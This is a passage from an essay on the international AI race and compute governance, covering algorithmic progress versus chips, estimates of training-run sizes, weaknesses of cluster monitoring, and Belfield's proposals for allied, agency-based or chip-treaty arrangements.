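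There is little direct evidence so far. The war with Iran exposed data centres in the Gulf to attack, but power stations and airports are targets in wars too, so this doesn't show that anyone attacks a data centre because of the AI inside it.

The "missile gap" is a better-documented warning. In the late 1950s, some American forecasters predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. By September 1961, American intelligence, using satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

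This is hard to reconcile with the result that teams are safest when they know nothing. Teams in the model assume that an unknown rival is average, whereas generals tend to assume the worst. Publishing the size and purpose of a civilian machine is therefore probably wise, even if rivals learn something from it. Classified facilities can't disclose much about their machines, which is a reason to keep university researchers' chips in a different building from those of the intelligence agencies.

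### Do chips decide the race?

Public funding for compute has less effect on the race if better methods can replace chips. Researchers often call such improvements algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the term broadly as better algorithms or data that reduce the training compute needed for the same capability.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best of their kind when they came out, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, though he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

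Some public machines could complete a training run of around 10^26 operations. If each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips did 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum at a common level of precision, the run would take about 17 months. A gigafactory with 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips could finish it in under two weeks. But neither machine would produce a model like Claude without Anthropic's data, methods and staff, and these estimates exclude the failed experiments that precede a final training run.

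Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards, adds further capability that early measurements miss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but that their scores on Anthropic's index of finished models rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

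Other research suggests that the value of better algorithms depends on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of past efficiency gains to the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as compute grows. The estimate involves a good deal of extrapolation, but it would mean that a country with few chips gets much less out of the same ideas.

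Some improvements do help everyone. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) lists several that work even on very limited hardware, including FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that, in small training runs, improvements in public data between 2019 and 2025 cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The largest of these runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the proportions could differ at the frontier.

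All this makes chips a better guide to who leads now than to who can catch up later. It also means that expensive security around model weights protects less of a lead that rests mainly on ideas. The slow cable that would delay the theft of the weights by three months could carry ten pages of instructions for training a better model in less than a second, and employees who change jobs can take what they know with them.

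The figure is also a problem for agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that some plans would let everyone publish their algorithms, on the assumption that only monitored clusters are big enough to use them. At the same speed per chip as before, 10,000 hidden H100s could do 10^26 operations in under ten months and would draw perhaps 14 megawatts. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may have used more. Inspectors would probably still catch anyone trying to lead the race, but they could miss a group trying to build last year's best model.

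### National, allied and international projects

If too many hostile teams make a race dangerous, states could merge their projects or put them under common rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains how control over chips could support both. The proposals borrow from nuclear governance, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects reactors and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits who may have weapons.

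| Arrangement | Who trains the best models | Likely effect on the race | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National project | One state, with its companies | Fewer rivals at home, more hostility abroad | Other states copy it |
| Allied partnership | The United States, allies and companies together | Fewer teams, but possibly two hostile blocs | Allies need access that Washington can't withdraw |
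| International agency | Companies, under national rules that the agency checks | As many teams, with a limit on cutting safety | Inspectors need to see secret sites |
| Chips agreement | Companies in countries that the agency certifies | Harder for uncertified countries to join | Better algorithms reduce the need for chips |

Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States and its allies would start with a pilot project, invest more if it worked, and later bring in the remaining frontier projects. Training would happen at a few very secure sites. Belfield expects this to be safer and more legitimate than a national project or one run by a technology giant. Sharing the cost would also help, since the trend in the paper implies a 5-gigawatt data centre in 2030.

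A merger may not reduce the danger if it divides the world into two camps. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, five fully informed teams with enmity 0.5 have a 67% risk of disaster, the same as two teams with enmity 1. An allied project would therefore have to avoid looking like an attempt to dominate China. It would also put a lot of power in one organisation, with no competitor to notice its mistakes.

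Allies also have reason to hesitate before closing their own programmes. They lost access to Anthropic's newest models without warning in June, so they would first want a treaty, and preferably copies of the weights in their own countries, though each extra copy would give thieves another place to steal them from.

The agency and the chips agreement would leave training to companies. Countries would write their own rules for large training runs, the agency would check them, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that governments control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. Chips are therefore easier to track. Auditors could send coded challenges to random chips and flag any that responded late, since those might be in use for a secret training run.

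Belfield warns that the proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly, and Kaplan's figures suggest that they have. Belfield expects training runs to grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4 in 2023 and the end of the decade. If that growth were steady, a leading model in 2026 would have used about 10^27 operations, but most new Claude models used less than 10^26, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order on AI. Rules with that threshold would have missed them. The EU's law uses 10^25, but any fixed threshold becomes less useful as methods improve. An agency could instead test finished models, as Kaplan proposes for developers, but it would find dangerous models only after they exist.

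Politics may be a bigger obstacle than measurement. In 1946 the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the plan failed. Belfield's partnership would likewise leave agreements with adversaries until last, when the allies' lead would be largest and China would have the most reason to distrust them. Countries could instead develop and test ways to check each other's data centres now, while no one is far enough ahead to refuse.
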